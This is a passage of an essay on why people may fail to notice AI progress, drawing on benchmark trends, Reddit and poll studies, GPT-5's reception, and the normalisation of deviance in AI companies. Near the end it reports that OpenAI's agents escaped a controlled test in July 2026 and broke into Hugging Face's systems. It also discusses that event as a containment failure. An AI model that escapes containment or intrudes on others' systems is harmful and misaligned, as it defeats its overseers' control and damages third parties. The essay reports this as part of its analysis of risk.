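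People also choose which tasks to give an AI, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed their choices as the models improved. If people assign harder work as the models improve, they may keep seeing about as many failures as before. Similarly, someone who moved a little further north every year as the climate warmed might feel no change in the winters. This would help hide progress, though people who looked back at their old requests would see how much harder their new ones were.

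AI has neither seasons nor cold years, and these two differences from the weather have opposite effects on how easily people notice change. Each January invites a comparison with earlier Januaries, but nothing in the calendar prompts people to compare today's AI with that of two years ago. They may compare it with last month's model instead, which would shorten the baseline and strengthen the analogy. However, about a quarter of years in the climate projection felt cooler than normal, and each of those gave people a reason to think that nothing had changed. The highest score on a capability index does not fall. A particular product can get worse, for example if a company replaces its model with a cheaper one, but the older and better results still show what is possible.

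The answer also depends on whether people judge improvements as amounts or as ratios. Going from 6-hour to 12-hour tasks adds 6 hours, and the next doubling adds 12. People who judged amounts would see a larger gain each time, even against a moving baseline, so the growth would become harder to overlook. If they judged ratios, as people roughly do with loudness, every doubling would seem the same size. Epoch AI similarly takes logarithms of time horizons, which turns their growth into an approximately straight line.

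If people judged AI progress by ratios, it would be more like the weather, because the gap between the present and a moving baseline would stay constant. But the gap would be huge. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would always be 64 times as long as they were two years earlier. People might stop being surprised by that rate of progress, but they would almost certainly still notice it.

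### Would pass-or-fail milestones make the gains plainer?

In the experiments with graphs of a frozen lake, a yes-or-no record made gradual warming more striking. An AI version might record whether the best model could complete, at least half the time, a software task that takes a person a working day. Such a record would mean more to most people than a two-point gain on an index, and it wouldn't depend on which model they used last.

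A lake that is slowly warming can switch between freezing and not freezing for decades, so its record contains a trend. AI usually reaches a milestone once and keeps the ability, so a single milestone shows when that happened but not how fast AI was improving before or afterwards, and people can get used to the new ability within months. A series of milestones would give a better idea of the pace. If time horizons doubled every four months, models would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in a year, and to 40-hour tasks about nine months later. People who remembered only those dates would know roughly how fast AI was improving, whatever they thought of the latest release.

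However, whether a model has passed a threshold is often less clear than whether a lake has frozen. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It had passed the two-hour mark by METR's definition, but not by the standard of a company that needed its software to work four times out of five.

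Testing conditions can matter as much as the threshold. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it used supporting software that rival developers couldn't use. With the benchmark's standard software, it scored 62.7%. Whether the model passed a 90% milestone would therefore depend on which software it used.

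Milestones without an agreed test are even easier to dispute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason as people do. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 replied that even a perfect score on their puzzles would not prove that AGI had arrived. Such a vague milestone may also be easy to move, because people used to what Astra can do could decide that AGI requires more.

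Evaluators could avoid these disputes by settling the tasks, the supporting software, the pass mark and the treatment of cheating before they test any model. They would also need to keep the old tests so that people could compare earlier failures with later passes. Adding longer milestones is expensive because someone has to find out how long the tasks take people. METR already relies on estimates for some tasks, and it would have to pay skilled professionals for a week's work to time a week-long task properly.

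## Do people in fact stop noticing AI progress?

No known study has done for AI what Moore and colleagues did for temperature, which would mean measuring how much comment each new model draws and relating it to how far the model surpasses those of earlier years. Their method would be hard to transfer because it compared counties with different weather histories, and a new model usually reaches most of its users within days of release. Comparing releases with one another wouldn't help much either, because too few models have taken the lead on Epoch AI's index for anyone to estimate the separate influence of several earlier periods. The existing evidence comes from ratings of unchanged models, counts of posts and opinion polls.

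### Harsher verdicts on models that have not changed

The closest test of a moving baseline for AI is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which examined votes on models that stayed the same throughout. Voters compared two models at a time and could vote that both were bad. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who started voting later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

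The study explains this with an old psychological theory that people judge a thing against a standard formed by their experience of everything of its kind. As AI improves, that standard rises, and people rate an unchanged model lower. The newcomers can't have learned their standard by voting, so they may have formed it by using AI elsewhere.

To check that the change came from the voters, the study measured the trend in "both are bad" verdicts for each frozen model with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. It then subtracted the month-by-month changes in verdicts on other frozen models. This would remove the effect of a general rise in standards but leave the effect of any problem specific to one model.

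But the questions can still change when the model and the voter stay the same. If people ask harder questions as AI improves, an unchanged model will fail more often, and the harsher judgments of it will be justified.

A rising standard is also different from a failure to notice progress. If voters became pickier because they had used better models, they had noticed the improvement at least enough to expect it. But average ratings could still fail to show it. Suppose voters reject 20% of a model's answers when it is new. A year later, they reject 30% of its answers and 20% of its successor's. The rejection rate for the latest model is still 20%, which looks like stagnation, but anyone who compared the two models side by side would prefer the newer one.

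### What people post about

Posts by ChatGPT users suggest that the novelty has worn off. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Like Moore and colleagues, they assume that people post about what they think is worth mentioning. Predictions about AI's future development fell from 5.6% of posts in January 2023 to 1.7% in November 2025. Discussion of how language models represent knowledge fell from 3.3% to 1.3%, and posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6%. Dai and colleagues conclude that users now take future improvements for granted.

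Requests for help changed too. Between January 2023 and November 2025, the share from people seeking guidance or asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% to 26%, while the share from people reporting that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. People had evidently formed firmer expectations, which fits the harsher votes on models that had not changed.

These trends show how the forum changed more than how its individual members changed. About half of each day's posts come from people who have never posted there before, so the people who speculated about the future in 2023 are mostly not the ones who complained in 2025. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that programmers may also have moved to specialised forums.

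Talk about AI has grown on a Reddit forum for teenagers. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) found AI keywords in 0.43% of the forum's posts from 2023 to 2025 and 1.08% from January to July 2026. The forum had fewer posts overall in 2026, so the rise in share overstates the growth, but the number of AI posts still rose by about two-thirds, from roughly 260 a month to 430. This is evidence against interest in AI fading generally. It is weaker evidence about whether people notice AI progress, since a post about a teacher who suspects a pupil of cheating with ChatGPT would also count.

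Internet searches could in principle show how much attention each AI release gets. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combined American Google searches for 20 AI terms into a monthly index of public attention. It checked the index against the share of Americans who told pollsters they had heard a lot about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57. But the comparison had only three data points, and three unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time. A monthly index of 20 terms also can't isolate the response to one model.

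Even a measure of attention to a single release would partly reflect other news. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and AI specialists reacted at once. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), the wider public's attention peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store and AI-related shares fell sharply. Many people may have been reacting more to the stock market than to what the model could do.

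### Why did GPT-5 disappoint people?

In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the ChatGPT forum had about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. Many people were disappointed. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport called the model marginally better than earlier ones in some uses and worse in others. He quoted the AI commentator Gary Marcus, who found it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, an older model that many users preferred.

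*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measured reactions to model releases in posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI. The study used a language model to classify each post's attitude to the AI it mentioned, and compared equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5 came out, the positive share of posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 percentage points, and the negative share rose by 10.3.

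This could be partly because people compare each new model with the previous one. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher than o3-pro on Epoch AI's index, but much higher than GPT-4. If people's impressions were as rough as in the earlier example of Claude Fable 5, about 36% of those who tried both GPT-5 and o3-pro would have thought GPT-5 was no better, while almost everyone who tried both GPT-5 and GPT-4 would have thought GPT-5 was better.

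But few ChatGPT users can have been comparing GPT-5 with o3-pro, a "thinking" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Hardly anyone was using such models nearly a year after they first came out, according to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Most people were going from GPT-4o to GPT-5, a gain of roughly 20 points on the index, so a short baseline can't explain why so many of them wanted the old model back.

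Their posts point to other reasons. Dai and colleagues found that 27% of the forum's posts that week expressed frustration with the new version, anger at the removal of GPT-4o or distress over missing conversations. At least 30% of these complaints involved emotional engagement, such as feeling attached to GPT-4o or using it for therapy. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also found more complaints about broken routines for writing and coding. Much of the anger was therefore about losing GPT-4o, and people would have felt it even if they had judged GPT-5's abilities accurately.

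Critics complained instead that GPT-5 fell short of their expectations. Newport writes that many people had hoped for a leap like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor say that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sometimes said the aim was usability rather than a leap in capabilities, but that constant hype drowned this out.

People seem to have judged GPT-5 against both inflated expectations and a short baseline. They expected a leap as large as GPT-4's in 2023, but compared GPT-5 with models from only a few months earlier. AI had improved enormously since GPT-4, but in smaller steps over more than two years.

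An experiment in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) suggests that expectations affect how people rate AI. People worked on three tasks with a model that was sometimes presented as better or worse than it was. Their opinion of the model improved more when it met their expectations and when they felt more capable afterward. Their actual performance on the tasks did not predict the change. People who like a model may also be more likely to say it met their expectations, which could explain part of the correlation.

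Researchers could have people use the original GPT-4 again to test whether their baseline had moved or they had only expected too much of GPT-5. Only those whose baseline had moved should be surprised by how poor GPT-4 seems.

Newport argued that progress really had slowed, because pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, was giving diminishing returns, and later techniques improved models only in narrower ways. If so, people would have had little to notice. But Epoch AI's index kept rising at about the same pace after GPT-5, so a lasting slowdown is not a good explanation.

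People may also miss progress because it happens in areas where they never test AI. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025), an essay in TIME, gives the example of a set of very hard science questions. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on them, and by September 2024 a model had outscored human experts. Most people never ask a chatbot such questions, and they still see it make elementary mistakes. Lovely adds that many mainstream news sites did not mention OpenAI's o3 model in the weeks after its announcement, though he gives no count.

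If Lovely is right, people should notice progress in work they do themselves. The reception of Anthropic's Claude 4 in May 2025 fits this. The share of positive posts rose by 5.3 points and the share of negative ones fell by 10.5, the most favourable change that Rahimzadeh and colleagues found for any release. The topics that grew most were about coding. Anthropic made its coding tool, Claude Code, generally available at the same time, so people may have been praising the tool as much as the model. Still, these programmers saw an improvement even though they had used other recent models.

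The longer trends in the same data also suggest that rising standards are not the whole explanation. From late 2022 to late 2025, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 46%. But from late 2023 to late 2025, the share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27%. If people's attitudes depended only on a standard that rose with the whole field, posts about both companies' models should have become more negative.

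Narayanan and Kapoor question whether people should watch capabilities at all. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that its effects will come gradually even if capabilities advance rapidly. On this view, someone whose working life has barely changed is right to report little change, regardless of benchmark scores. They found it strange that interest in their work surged after GPT-5, because their argument does not depend on progress stalling. They ask how good people's evidence about AI's trajectory was if one product update could change their view of it.

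That advice is sensible for judging AI's effect on jobs. It works less well for accidents, because a company can lose control of a system before the system has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did serious harm during a test.

### Has public concern faded?

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked the same question about AI every year since 2021. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report these percentages for people who were more concerned than excited:

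| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Over about the same period, ChatGPT users largely stopped speculating about the future on their forum. The share of posts about AI's social impacts and risks held steady, at 4.5% in January 2023 and 4.4% in November 2025. This looks similar to the result for cold weather, where people's mood stayed worse after they had stopped remarking on the cold.

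The resemblance is weaker than it seems, because Moore and colleagues studied how people responded to the same anomaly year after year, whereas AI was far more capable in 2026 than in 2023. If concern followed capability, it should have risen. It did not, which could be because people judge AI against a moving baseline, so steady growth always looks the same size.

Pew's question may also be too coarse to show a rise in concern. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Many people's worries may also have little to do with what the best models can do.

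The steady total also hides opposite trends by age. Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, as we would expect if they were getting used to AI. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% to 55%. Most of these younger adults say they use chatbots, so familiarity hasn't reassured them. Jobs may be part of the reason, since the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

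*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reports a poll that dealt more directly with progress itself. In it, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The question mixes how fast people think AI is moving with how fast they want it to move. But people who thought AI had stalled would have little reason to call it too fast, so most Americans seem to know that it is advancing. A single poll can't show whether they have become more or less aware of this, or whether they know roughly how large the advances are.

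### Did the incidents of 2026 change people's minds?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and leaders of major AI companies called for slower development. Pew finished its survey on 28 June, so its 2026 figures show opinion just before these events.

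Polls taken afterwards found widespread worry. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. In it, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. Ten days later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

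High figures after an incident don't show that the incident raised them. The best evidence of a change comes from a question that Reuters/Ipsos had asked since March. In September, 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and higher than in any earlier round. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, a difference of up to nearly four points could arise by chance. The August poll also came after the attack on Hugging Face, so the rise since then can't show people's first reaction to it.

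Most people had at least heard the news. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Any shift in opinion is harder to explain because the attack, the resignation and the companies' warnings all reached the public within about two months.

These polls stop in early October 2026, too soon to show how long any change lasted. Hurricanes raised local talk about climate change for only a few weeks, though concern may last longer than talk. Pew could repeat its question in 2027 to see whether concern has moved out of the narrow range it has kept since 2023. If there are more incidents, researchers could also compare how strongly people react to each one, much as Moore and colleagues did for repeated cold.

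### Getting used to risk inside AI companies

People inside an organisation can get used to danger in a way that has little to do with forgetting. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and described the "normalisation of deviance", in which an organisation repeatedly departs from a safety norm without disaster until its members regard the departure as normal.

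NASA's engineers had noticed and documented that seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were eroding. But each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. Unlike people with a moving baseline, NASA's staff saw the change but came to tolerate more of it, so a better graph of the erosion might not have helped.

A run of successes is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%.

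Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same process. They identify four causes from *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and look for each in AI development:

- **Pressure to produce.** NASA's delayed schedule meant that engineers had to prove a launch unsafe in order to stop it. AI companies compete to release models first.
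- **Past success taken as proof.** When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, developers treat this as support for both the model and the tests.
- **Information that doesn't reach decision-makers.** Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally and often did not report them. AI companies' safety teams may likewise have little influence over release decisions.
- **Weak outside oversight.** Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the aviation regulator. AI companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

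Barkett and colleagues offer this as an analogy. They did not measure attitudes or decisions inside any AI company, and they write that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left AI companies in protest, and companies have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen in organisations that are learning from experience. The three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they can show how the process works but not how often it leads to disaster. Other organisations may have faced the same pressures and avoided an accident.

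Barkett and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that the danger is real. The attack shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but it would be a case of normalisation of deviance only if staff had seen earlier warning signs and come to accept them. The attack alone can't show that they did.

The analogy also fits AI imperfectly because engineers could inspect a seal and measure its erosion, while it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. AI has few settled safety norms to depart from, so whatever companies currently do tends to become the standard. But AI companies employ many people who study these risks, and Barkett and colleagues concede that the field is more aware of them than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage.

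They propose a test that needs only public documents. Researchers would collect every version of the companies' safety policies and note whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser and what had happened just before it. If companies were learning, the changes should follow new information about safety, whereas if they were normalising risk, the rules should loosen after competitors' moves.
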